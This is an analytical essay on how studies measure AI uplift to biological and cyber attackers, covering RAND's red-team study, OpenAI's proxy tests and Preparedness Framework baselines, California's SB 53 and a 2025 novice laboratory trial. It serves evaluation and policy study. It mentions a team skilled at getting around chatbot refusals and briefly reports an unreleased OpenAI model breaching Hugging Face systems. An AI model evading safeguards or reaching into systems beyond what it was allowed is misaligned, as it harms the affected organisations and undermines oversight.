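Four biology experts and four security experts scored the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), discussed their disagreements at a two-day meeting and then scored the plans again. A plan's overall "viability" was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores (the square root of their product). A plan with scores of 9 and 1 gets 3 rather than the ordinary average of 5, so strength in one area can't fully make up for weakness in the other.

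| Teams | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only (4 teams) | 3.52 | – | – |
| Internet and LLM A (4 teams) | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and LLM B (4 teams) | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| All teams with AI (8 teams) | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

None of these differences is close to statistical significance, as the p-values show. Each p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if AI had no effect. The teams with AI did slightly worse on average. Some members using LLM B reported that checking its answers took so long that it may have slowed them down. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as its main term partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

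Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what the models of summer 2023 could assist with. The low scores support part of this conclusion, because experts judged none of the plans good enough to carry out. The evidence that AI gave no uplift is weaker, because a rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval for its effect of about −1.2 to +0.8 points. The upper end is almost a tenth of the scale's range, the size of effect that Gupta and colleagues would count as material. Mouton and colleagues say they could have detected an effect of about one point, and that detecting one of 0.22 would have taken a sample ten times as large.

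One unusual team can also change the result, because there were only four internet-only teams. The internet-only team in the fourth scenario spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise and got the lowest score of the four. Without that scenario, the internet-only average rises to 3.70, the AI average falls to 3.14, and the gap grows from 0.22 to 0.56 points.

RAND tested the chatbots with their refusals in place. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and one team said it went back to Google. The study therefore measured how much safeguarded chatbots helped beyond the internet alone, whereas a claim that a model lacks a capability has to hold without safeguards. The internet-only baseline was also narrower than a real group would have, because RAND barred printed materials, the dark web and sources in other languages.

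Three extra teams, all with AI, worked on the third scenario. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The internet-only team in the same scenario scored 3.57. RAND had no comparable team of novices without AI, which might have scored even lower, so these scores don't show that AI failed to help novices.

The remaining team was skilled at getting around chatbots' refusals and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. Mouton and colleagues attribute this mostly to careful reading of scientific papers rather than to the chatbot. Only four experts scored the plan, and it did not go through the discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put it below the main teams' best score, 5.11.

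Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, inferred from this that a team's members probably matter more than whether it has a chatbot. He also thought RAND's public conclusion, that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor, might overstate the findings of a study that tested only planning. He added that other researchers cannot compare RAND's results with those for known models because RAND did not name the models it tested.

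### Experts for hire and expert scores

The baseline can include a human expert whom the attacker could hire. Researchers also measure models against experts by comparing their test scores. If a report describes a model only as "worse than experts", readers may not know which comparison applies.

Whether an attacker could hire an expert depends on who the attacker is and how much they can spend. An amateur with $1,000 can't pay an expert for long, and a biologist who hears what the work is for may refuse or call the police. The three-point uplift in the first table is the right figure for an actor who can hire an expert, but it greatly understates the model's value to a novice who can't.

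Comparing a model's test score with an expert's helps show whether the model could replace an expert, not whether it could help a novice. Suppose novices with a search engine score 25% on a test, a model scores 50% and experts score 70%. The model's score supports the claim that it cannot replace an expert. It doesn't support the claim that the model cannot help novices, because it scores twice as high as they do. Experts might also benefit if the model correctly answers some questions they would get wrong.

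OpenAI relied on tests of this kind when it released o1-preview in September 2024. It said the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but could not meaningfully help novices create one, because that requires "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". A laboratory test was still in development, so OpenAI used three multiple-choice tests as proxies. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Luca Righetti compared the results with the expert scores he could find.

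| Test | o1-preview | Experts | Differences in conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA: finding mistakes in laboratory instructions | 81% | About 79% | Experts could use the internet; unclear for the model |
| Gryphon Scientific's test of unwritten laboratory knowledge | 69% (near-final version) | Not reported | Unknown |
| Cloning Scenarios: working out the results of DNA experiments | 39% (near-final version) | 60% | Experts had specialist DNA software; the model did not |

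Righetti argued that a proxy test supports OpenAI's claim only if it is clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly fails it. ProtocolQA is probably easier, but o1-preview did about as well as the experts. OpenAI's report did not mention the experts' score, which Righetti took from the test's makers. Outsiders could not tell whether 69% on the Gryphon test was a failure. Such tests often contain questions with disputed answers, so experts might score no higher.

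The model scored well below experts on Cloning Scenarios, but the test's makers designed it to show whether AI can assist professional biologists with new research. Some weapons don't involve such work, so a model could fail this test and still help a novice. The model also had to answer each question in one go, whereas an expert could spend up to an hour breaking it into smaller problems.

A novice working with a model may also do better than the model alone. In an earlier OpenAI test with long written answers, novices scored 20–30% with the internet alone and 50–70% with the internet and GPT-4o, while experts with the internet scored 30–50%. OpenAI later reported a score of around 0% for GPT-4o by itself. Righetti compiled these figures from several documents and warns that OpenAI may have changed the questions or the scoring before the later report. If the figures are comparable, GPT-4o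 helped novices outscore experts on a test where it scored around 0% by itself.

Human involvement can also lower the score. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that models working alone often outscored the novices who used them. A developer therefore can't reliably infer how novices will do with a model from how the model does by itself, and has to test the two together. Novices with AI also outscored experts with only the internet on three of four sets of biology questions, but the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the study doesn't show that they would lose with more time.

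None of this means that o1-preview was dangerous. Multiple-choice tests are weak evidence of hands-on skill, and OpenAI may have been right about that obstacle. In a small study, the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview and other models DNA software and saw no clear effect on the cloning test. Righetti concluded that the published results were not enough to determine whether the model met OpenAI's threshold for helping novices.

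McCaslin and colleagues ask developers who compare a model with people to report who the participants were, how they recruited them, how they got them to perform well and how the participants' test differed from the model's. They ask developers without a human comparison to explain why and offer a different comparison. Reporting these details would have answered several of Righetti's questions, but not whether an expert's score was the right comparison for a claim about novices.

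### How control groups leak

To measure a model's uplift over the internet alone, researchers need a control group that uses the internet without AI. This has become difficult because search engines place AI-written summaries above their results, and many web pages now contain text written by chatbots.

Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summaries. Their platform recorded every use of its AI models, but they couldn't rule out that participants used a chatbot elsewhere. They thought cheating unlikely because most people on the written tasks worked on site for an hourly wage, with no bonus for good scores. A few participants also found some of the test questions posted online in full. This makes the internet look more useful than it would be for a real project, which has no published set of answers.

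The 2025 laboratory trial with novices went further and blocked known AI tools on the devices and the network, but 4 of its 76 control participants still admitted to occasional AI use.

The effect of such leaks is easy to estimate. Let c be the share of the control group who secretly use AI as much as the AI group does, and n the share of the AI group who ignore it. If these people are otherwise typical, the control group's success rate rises by c × (p1 − p0) and the AI group's falls by n × (p1 − p0), so:

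observed uplift = (1 − c − n) × (p1 − p0)

Suppose the true success rates are 10% without AI and 30% with it. If a quarter of the control group cheats by using AI and 15% of the AI group never opens the chatbot, the researchers will see rates of 15% and 27%. The uplift will appear to be 12 points instead of 20, and the ratio 1.8 instead of 3. With a tolerance of 15 points, the developer would wrongly conclude that the model provides no uplift. The correction is small for the laboratory trial. Even if all four people had used AI fully, a 20-point effect would have shrunk only to about 19.

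Prior experience is harder to exclude. Someone in the control group who has spent two years learning from chatbots still has that knowledge when a firewall blocks access to them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* assumes that most such studies will recruit college students, who probably already know AI systems well. Participants can also carry knowledge from one task to another within a study. Ten of Zhang and colleagues' participants alternated between tasks with AI and tasks without it. This controls for differences between people, but someone may learn a method from a chatbot in one task and use it in the next, when they are supposed to have only the internet.

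These leaks all make uplift look smaller, which favours a developer who wants to claim there is none. Strict rules can make it look larger. Researchers often forbid participants in both groups to email a friend or post a question on a forum. The AI group can still ask the model, so part of the measured uplift may come from being able to ask questions at all. A real attacker might have a knowledgeable friend, though asking for help with a weapon is risky.

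### Whether attackers still search without AI

McCaslin and colleagues quote a definition under which human uplift studies measure a model's effect "relative to status quo tools (e.g. internet search)". In early 2023, the status quo was roughly internet search. By 2026 it includes AI, and researchers need firewalls and special instructions to recreate a search engine without AI. A real attacker has no reason to follow such instructions. If the claim is about what one more model adds, an internet-only group no longer represents what the actor would use without that model.

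There is still a good case for keeping the internet-only group, because it shows what AI as a whole contributes. That matters to a government deciding whether to make every company block certain help. If all models refused reliably and nobody could download an unrestricted one, attackers would have to search without AI. A company deciding about a single release faces a narrower question, because its competitors' models would still be available if its own refused. An internet-only group also makes it easier to compare trials from different years, though the internet changes too. Companies differ on whether to fix the baseline to a particular year.

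A claim of no uplift is usually harder to support against an internet-only baseline than against one that also includes older models. If a new model adds at most five points over internet search alone, it will normally add no more than that for somebody who also has older models, because those models already provide some of the same help. The exception would be an older tool that becomes useful only in combination with the new model.

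A large uplift over internet search doesn't imply a large uplift over older models, because it may come almost entirely from abilities those models already have. In the first table, the new model adds 20 points to internet search alone but only seven to internet search with older models. A trial with just an internet-only group and a new-model group would miss this difference.

A third group, with the internet and existing AI models, would measure both. Adding it requires 50% more participants if the groups stay the same size. Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4 came close to this design, because another group used Claude Sonnet 4. The average score with Opus 4 was about 2.5 times the score with the internet alone, but only 1.5 times the score with Sonnet 4. Anthropic released the two models together, so an attacker could not yet have used Sonnet 4 instead. If Sonnet 4 had been on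 the market for a year, a developer could have reported either ratio accurately, and only the first would have been close to Anthropic's tolerance of 2.8.

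## Baselines fixed to a year and baselines that move

When a baseline includes older AI models, the developer has to decide which ones. A fixed baseline is the set of tools available in a named year, and it stays the same for every later model. Anthropic's comparison with the online resources of 2023 uses a fixed baseline. A moving baseline is whatever people can use on the day a model comes out, so each release joins the baseline for the next one. Comparisons with the two baselines lead to nearly the same conclusion in the first year, but they can lead to opposite conclusions after several years of releases.

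### OpenAI's reference years

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 uses two reference years, and for some thresholds none.

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", which means help they would not have had with "unlimited access" to the tools available in 2021. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so very few people used a chatbot for research in the baseline year. "Unlimited access" seems to include paid journals and specialist software that a real novice couldn't afford. That raises the chance of success without the model and so lowers the measured uplift.

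The baseline for OpenAI's "net new" test, which covers a harm's scale, its cost and the actor behind it, is existing tools "but without access to frontier AI". The year 2021 is only an example of a cut-off date. Excluding frontier AI matters more than the year, because it would keep advanced models out of the baseline even if OpenAI moved the date forward.

| OpenAI threshold | What the model's help is compared with |
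|---|---|
| High, biology and chemistry | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| High, cyber | "Existing bottlenecks", with no year |
| High, AI self-improvement | OpenAI's researchers as of 2024 |
| Critical, AI self-improvement (one of two tests) | The pace of AI progress in 2024 |
| Critical, biology and cyber | Nothing; OpenAI lists abilities the model must have |

OpenAI's High cyber threshold concerns models that remove existing bottlenecks to large cyber operations, but it gives no year, so it is unclear what "existing" refers to. If one model removes a bottleneck, one could argue that an equally capable successor removes nothing, because the bottleneck is already gone. OpenAI does not appear to read the threshold that way, since it rated several models in a row as High, but the wording allows it.

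A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for AI research if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline. They already had AI coding tools in 2024, so the help they were getting from those tools then doesn't count. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the choice of year in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He wrote that OpenAI would already have been very close to the threshold in April 2025 with a 2021 baseline, and asked why OpenAI should be allowed to use 2024 instead.

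OpenAI first released a model it rated High for AI self-improvement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If Mowshowitz's estimate for 2021 was right, using 2024 as the reference year instead may have delayed that rating by up to a year and a half. There is still a reasonable case for 2024. OpenAI wants to know when AI research starts to speed up beyond its recent pace, and a comparison with 2021 would also count a speed-up that had already happened without disaster. Mowshowitz worries that this reasoning can be repeated every few years.

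One test for the Critical threshold shows what such repetition would do. A model passes it by producing a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining this for several months. If research sped up by 50% every year, it would cross the threshold in 2028, at just over five times its 2024 speed. If OpenAI instead compared each year with the year before, the figure would always be 1.5 times, and research would never cross the threshold, however fast it became.

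### Six small steps

The same thing can happen with help for attackers. Suppose novices have a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task with the tools available in some starting year. Six models are then released in turn, and each raises that chance by three percentage points. Each developer tolerates an uplift of up to five points and compares its model with what was available just before the release.

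| Release | Novices' chance of success | Uplift over the previous release | Uplift over the starting year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | – | – |
| 1 | 8% | 3 points | 3 points |
| 2 | 11% | 3 points | 6 points |
| 3 | 14% | 3 points | 9 points |
| 4 | 17% | 3 points | 12 points |
| 5 | 20% | 3 points | 15 points |
| 6 | 23% | 3 points | 18 points |

Every release passes when compared with its predecessor, so every developer can truthfully claim that its model provides no uplift beyond the tolerance. But the novices' success rate still rises by 18 percentage points in total. If a thousand of them tried, 230 would succeed instead of 50. Only the first release passes if each is compared with the starting year instead.

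If each release adds g points and the tolerance is d points, every release passes under a moving baseline as long as g is at most d. Under a fixed baseline, releases fail once their number exceeds d ÷ g. Here that is 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7, so the second release fails.

The later steps look even smaller as ratios. The first release multiplies the chance of success by 1.6 and the sixth by only 1.15, although both add three percentage points. Over the whole series, the chance rises by a factor of 4.6.

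Small increases are also hard to detect. A trial would need about 1,050 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 8% at the usual significance level, and about 2,900 to detect the last step, from 20% to 23%. Comparing the sixth release with the starting year, 23% against 5%, would need only about 55. Developers that run ordinary-sized trials against the previous model could therefore find no significant difference six times in a row, even though a single trial against the fixed baseline would probably find a large one.

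The result under a moving baseline also depends on how often developers release models. A single model that raised the chance from 5% to 23% would fail, but the same gain spread over six releases would pass, even if nobody split it up on purpose. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could develop and deploy better models more often than ever, and more frequent releases mean smaller steps between them. Its framework calls for a new assessment of any updated model that has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. Because the biological threshold uses a 2021 baseline, gains from small updates add up towards it instead of being counted from zero each time.

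The example assumes that gains add up neatly, which real ones may not. Some releases would add nothing for novices, and others might add ten points and fail under either baseline. It also assumes that attackers can get the dangerous help from each model. If nobody could get round the first five models' refusals, attackers would still have to rely on the tools of the starting year. A sixth model released without such protection would then add 18 points even under a moving baseline. A developer that uses a moving baseline therefore has to know both how capable other companies' models are and how well their safeguards work.

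### When a release adds nothing

A fixed baseline has the opposite fault. Suppose that after the six unprotected releases, a seventh company releases a model that helps novices exactly as much as the sixth, so their chance of success stays at 23%. Measured against the starting year, the seventh model provides an uplift of 18 points and fails by a wide margin, although its release makes no attack more likely.

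Under a fixed baseline, a model can fail even if it is worse than the ones people already have. Suppose an eighth model, used with only the tools of the starting year, raises novices' success to 12%. This seven-point uplift exceeds the tolerance, but no sensible attacker would choose this model when a better one is available.

Protecting these two models would have drawbacks and, as long as the others remain unprotected, little benefit. Filters on biology questions also block some students and researchers. A small company might be unable to afford the checks, while the larger companies that released the first six models before anyone objected would keep their customers.

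A fixed baseline also becomes harder to reproduce. Researchers can tell a control group to avoid AI, but they can't easily give it the internet of 2021. If papers published since then had raised novices' success with ordinary web search from 5% to 9%, a trial that used today's web would find an uplift of 14 points for the sixth model instead of 18. Novices using only a search engine might also do worse today than in 2021, for example if suppliers of laboratory materials now checked their customers more strictly.

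So a company deciding whether to release one model has good reason to ask what that release would change. But if it asks only that, it may never notice the 18 points.

### The argument for judging marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for the moving comparison in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, and open ones are those whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download. The paper defines marginal risk as the risk that open models add beyond closed models or technology that already existed, such as web search. Written out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

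1. The risk that matters in deciding whether to restrict a model is the harm that its release would add.
2. Attackers can already use other tools, including search engines and closed models, so some of the harm would happen anyway.
3. Existing defences stop some attacks whatever tool the attacker used. An email filter, for example, may block a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it.
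4. If a model adds little to what attackers can already do, and defences can deal with what it does add, restricting it prevents little harm.
5. Restricting open models also has costs, because such models help research, competition and outside scrutiny.
6. Anyone who proposes a restriction should therefore show that the model adds risk, and not only that somebody could misuse it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found that research at the time was not enough to establish the marginal risk of open models in several areas, including cyber attacks and biological weapons. This was a fair criticism of studies without a control group, such as the Llama 2 hackathon. But a lack of evidence about marginal risk does not show that the risk is small, and premise 6 leaves open who should act, and how, while the risk is unknown.

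The six small steps are a problem for premise 1. If regulators or companies judge each release only by what it adds, they may approve every one and end up with a total that none of them would have approved at the start. A city could reach the same result by judging each new factory only by how much it adds to the smoke already in the air.

Defenders of marginal risk can reply that withholding one model does not undo the others. In the example, a company that withheld the sixth model would keep novices at 20% instead of 23%, but could not restore the original 5%. Withholding the seventh would have no effect. It would also be unfair to blame one developer for the whole 18-point increase, since it contributed three points or none.

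That reply is correct about any single decision, but a rule covers many decisions. Suppose six companies have equally capable models, and access to any one of them raises novices' success rate from 5% to 23%. The rate stays at 5% only if all six companies protect their models effectively. As long as one competitor is careless, each company can therefore say that its own safeguards would change nothing. If all six act on that reasoning, the rate rises to 23%, which they could have prevented by acting together. This favours marginal risk as a guide for a company acting alone, and a fixed baseline for a government or an industry agreement that can bind everyone.

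A moving baseline needs a further correction for open models, because nobody can recall them. A developer might release a model's weights, arguing that a closed chatbot already offers similar help. The chatbot's company can add a filter a month later, but the downloadable model will keep giving that help for years. A fair moving baseline for an open release would count only the alternatives likely to remain available for as long as people can use the model.

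### What OpenAI does when a competitor is less careful

OpenAI's framework has a section called "Marginal risk", which applies the argument to safeguards. It covers the case in which another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI writes that this could raise the baseline risk in the world and limit how much its own safeguards can achieve. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

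- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

This section does not change the capability thresholds. A model that helps novices far more than the tools of 2021 did remains High even if every competitor offers the same help. OpenAI judges a model's capability against a fixed baseline but allows a moving one when deciding how much protection the model needs. A competitor's release could therefore justify weaker safeguards but not a claim that OpenAI's model lacks the capability.

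News reports described the section more broadly. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework also requires that the rival's safeguards be weaker and that all three conditions hold, though the practical effect might be as Fortune described in some cases. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement published with the framework, is closer to the text, but it mentions only systems that a rival releases and omits those a rival develops without releasing.

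The conditions would still allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards substantially. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a competitor's stop 20%. OpenAI could reduce its own to 25% and still be more protective than the competitor. It could also argue that overall risk had barely increased, because attackers would already be using the competitor's model. If the competitor then improved its safeguards to 95%, OpenAI's would be the weakest available, and the section contains no rule for restoring the old level. The first condition also has the problem of the six small steps, because each change in a series could be too small to be "meaningful".

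OpenAI also considers the risk from other companies' models in its ordinary decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews safeguards, considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether protections are sufficient. The three conditions don't apply to these reviews. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge any formal adjustment, so outsiders would probably learn of one, but they might not learn how much weight the group gave a competitor's model in an ordinary review.

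### OpenAI's later documents

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework repeats the 2021 comparison word for word to define the middle tier of risk from biological and chemical weapons. The document has no section on marginal risk and does not mention the 2024 baseline for AI research. It defines its tiers for loss of control, which include risks from self-improvement, by comparing a model with human experts, without specifying a year.

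The lowest weapons tier adds a moving baseline to the fixed one. It covers models with "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", again with no year. If public information had improved enough since 2021, a model could fit both this tier and the higher one, because it might add little to what people can find today but a good deal to what they could find in 2021. OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, so it would presumably choose the higher tier, but the document has no explicit rule for this case.

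In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, still applied the April 2025 wording of the Critical cyber threshold to Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, promised to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment and better reflect what future models can do. The announcement doesn't mention baselines. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the revision to models reaching the Critical thresholds and to an unreleased OpenAI model's breach of systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

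On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the Critical cyber threshold, and linked to the April 2025 framework. The November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra still used the High and Critical thresholds for all three tracked categories. The rewrite may still change the reference years. Moving from 2021 to, say, 2025 would add several generations of chatbots to the biological baseline, unless OpenAI kept the exclusion of frontier AI and extended it to that baseline.

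### The baseline in California's SB 53

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety duties of large AI developers, sets a baseline without naming a year. The law requires these developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", and its definition of that term determines what the framework must cover. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the routes to harm in the definition include expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyber attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

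One exclusion from the definition of catastrophic risk, in the bill text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers information that a model outputs if that information is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" and available "from a source other than a foundation model". If a chatbot repeats a passage from a textbook that anyone can read online, the risk from that passage is not a catastrophic risk under the law, however dangerous the passage may be.

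The last phrase excludes AI models from the baseline. Suppose companies A and B both offer chatbots that explain the same dangerous procedure, and no website or book explains it in a similar way. Without the phrase, each company could count the information as already public because the other's chatbot provides it, even though the information is available only because of these two companies.

The phrase also deals with the six small steps, at least for information. A developer can't point to the previous five models, so it has to compare its model's output with what people could learn without any of them. But under SB 53 that baseline changes as people publish more. If a scientist publishes a dangerous method next year, a model that repeats it falls under the exclusion from then on, which wouldn't happen if the baseline were fixed at 2021 or 2023.

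The two kinds of source are harder to separate in practice, because people post chatbots' answers online. A website is literally a source other than a foundation model, even if a model wrote every word on it. A developer could argue that its own model's output became public in the required sense once a user copied it to a forum. A court might reject this argument as contrary to the purpose of the phrase, but the wording doesn't clearly rule it out.

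"Substantially similar form" will probably cause more disputes. Suppose a model takes the steps of a method from 40 technical papers and combines them into clear instructions for a beginner. The instructions were not public, though all the facts in them were, and much of the help that novices get from a model may be of this kind. A narrow reading of "form" would leave these instructions covered by the law, while a broad one would exclude nearly everything a model learned from published text. The exclusion also applies only to information, so if a model itself breaks into a network, published descriptions of the same attack wouldn't take the break-in outside the definition.

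A summary can easily lose the phrase that keeps this baseline from moving. A committee analysis from the California Assembly keeps the phrase in full. Another analysis, from the California Legislature, lists the exemption among the bill's amendments and describes it as covering information "in substantially the same form as a publicly available source". Somebody who read only that line could reasonably think that a competitor's public chatbot was such a source, which would make the baseline move.

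The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a position closer to that of Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. The second public draft of its voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (January 2025), emphasises marginal risk, so that developers consider what a model adds to the risk that exists without it. Under this approach, the company behind the sixth release in the example could report an uplift of three points if it counted competitors' models as part of the existing risk. Under SB 53, the same company could not use the first five models to show that the information its model provides was already public.

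## What trials with novices found, and how the finding depends on the question

The largest laboratory trial of AI help for beginners used internet search without AI as its baseline. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. People with AI models completed the main set of tasks about as often as people with only the internet, but they did better on one of those tasks and got further through the others. A developer and a critic can therefore both quote the trial accurately to support opposite conclusions.

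### The Active Site trial

The 153 participants in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the kinds of laboratory work involved. Between June 26 and August 22, 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions, a total of 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work.

The trial had five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was a warm-up in handling small amounts of liquid. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot multiply by itself. The last was a measurement task.

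The researchers told participants only the goal of each task. Participants had to work out the method themselves, choose supplies from a list that included useless ones, and try again when they failed. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before the researchers randomly assigned them to groups. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the companies' filters for dangerous requests switched off. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

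Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and free supplies, which a real attacker would have to find and pay for. The tasks were separate, so nobody had to use their own results from one stage in the next. But participants could not study between sessions, ask another person for help or continue after eight weeks.

Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three core tasks as the one main endpoint. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

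This result counts against an absolute inability claim that tolerates only a small success rate. Four of 77 people succeeded, so the true rate probably lies between about 1.4% and 13%, which is above a tolerance of 1%. Some beginners can do this laboratory work with AI, and about as many can do it without AI.

The result fits better with a claim of no uplift, but only if the developer tolerates a fairly large uplift. The difference between the groups was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval of roughly −9 to +6. Because a null result rules out only effects outside its interval, a developer could make the claim if it tolerates an uplift of ten points, but not if it tolerates only five.

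The tasks in Anthropic's small 2024 pilot were so basic that the model had little room to help. The core sequence in the Active Site trial had the opposite problem, a floor effect, because 94% of participants failed it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a rough calculation, reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people in each group.

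The trial rules out the large effect that many specialists expected. In a separate survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had predicted that 12% would succeed with the internet and 27% with AI. The 12% figure is compatible with the internet group's result, since five successes out of 76 could come from a true rate of up to about 15%, but the 27% figure is far outside the plausible range for the AI group.

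One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reports that the trial led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. The co-author also values the trial for measuring what novices can do without AI, which experts had disputed for years. That measurement is useful even if the trial was too small to estimate uplift precisely, because later trials need a realistic baseline success rate to decide how many people to recruit.

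### Other questions put to the same data

The researchers also analysed single tasks, speed and partial progress.

| Question | AI group | Internet group | Status of the analysis | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did people complete all three core tasks? | 5.2% | 6.6% | Main endpoint, registered in advance | No large uplift |
| Did they succeed at growing cells? | 68.8% | 55.3% | Secondary endpoint | Uplift, but not statistically significant |
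| Did they succeed at it if they attended nearly every session? | 79.7% | 62.5% | Secondary endpoint, smaller group | Uplift |
| How soon did they succeed at it? | About six days sooner | – | Supporting analysis | Uplift |
| How far did they get through the steps of each task? | Ahead at 21 of 22 steps | Ahead at one | Exploratory | Uplift in partial progress |
| How much does AI help with a typical task? | 1.42 times the success rate | – | Chosen after the results were in | Modest uplift, or none |

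The clearest evidence of uplift comes from the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Among them, 51 of the 64 with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 40 of the 64 without it (p = 0.025).

Leaving out the 25 people who missed more sessions weakens the protection of random assignment, since those who stay in one group may differ from those who stay in the other. This is probably a small problem, because the groups lost similar numbers of people, 13 and 12. A larger problem is that the researchers compared the groups on four tasks in this way. Even if AI had no effect on any of them, there would be nearly a one in ten chance that at least one comparison reached that level of significance.

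But the people who kept attending may resemble the threat actor more closely than the full group does, because someone set on making a weapon presumably wouldn't drop out for a better summer job, as a student might. A developer whose claim is about determined novices should therefore take the 17-point gap seriously, even though it was not the trial's main result.

The six-day figure mixes quicker success with more frequent success, because people who never succeeded count as if they had taken until the last day. This avoids having to guess when they would have finished, which was the obstacle to measuring time saved in the earlier deadline example. Participants worked on several tasks at once, so the researchers treat the six days as a sign of general efficiency, not as the exact time that AI saves on this task. Six days would matter little to an attacker with a year. The AI group also needed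 fewer attempts.

The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent. Anybody who reached the fifth step of a task had already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries through to the later steps. Using a model that allows for this, the researchers estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The AI group also did better on the intermediate milestone the researchers had registered in advance for each task, except in virus production, where it did slightly worse.

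Success rates for whole tasks show a similar pattern. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, reports that 18% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group produced the virus. The rates were 82% and 78% for the warm-up, and 10% and 7% for the final measurement. The AI group did worse only in assembling DNA, at 16% against 18%. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants can change the result for the core sequence. If two more people with AI had completed it, their rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the internet group's.

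Because the numbers were small, the researchers fitted one statistical model to all five tasks, so that results on each task informed the estimates for the others. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42 on a typical task (95% range 0.74 to 2.62) and by 1.32 on the core sequence (95% range 0.69 to 2.35). The raw ratio for the core sequence was 0.79, so the choice of analysis determined whether AI appeared to be a slight disadvantage or a modest advantage.

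The researchers label this estimate as post hoc, meaning they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. It is therefore weaker evidence than the registered endpoint, but it is still a sensible use of the data, because the main endpoint ignores everything that the other 144 people achieved. The estimate also puts an upper limit on the effect. A developer that tolerates a ratio of up to 2.8, as Anthropic did for its planning exercise with Claude Opus 4, could use either range to claim that there was no uplift, but a developer with a tolerance of 1.5 could not.

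### Wrong advice from the models

The trial's researchers thought AI did not help with assembling DNA partly because the models often made mistakes in analysing genetic sequences and choosing supplies, both of which the task required. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often. Participants with AI seem to have noticed the lack of benefit, since they became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that it was helping them. Over the same period, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

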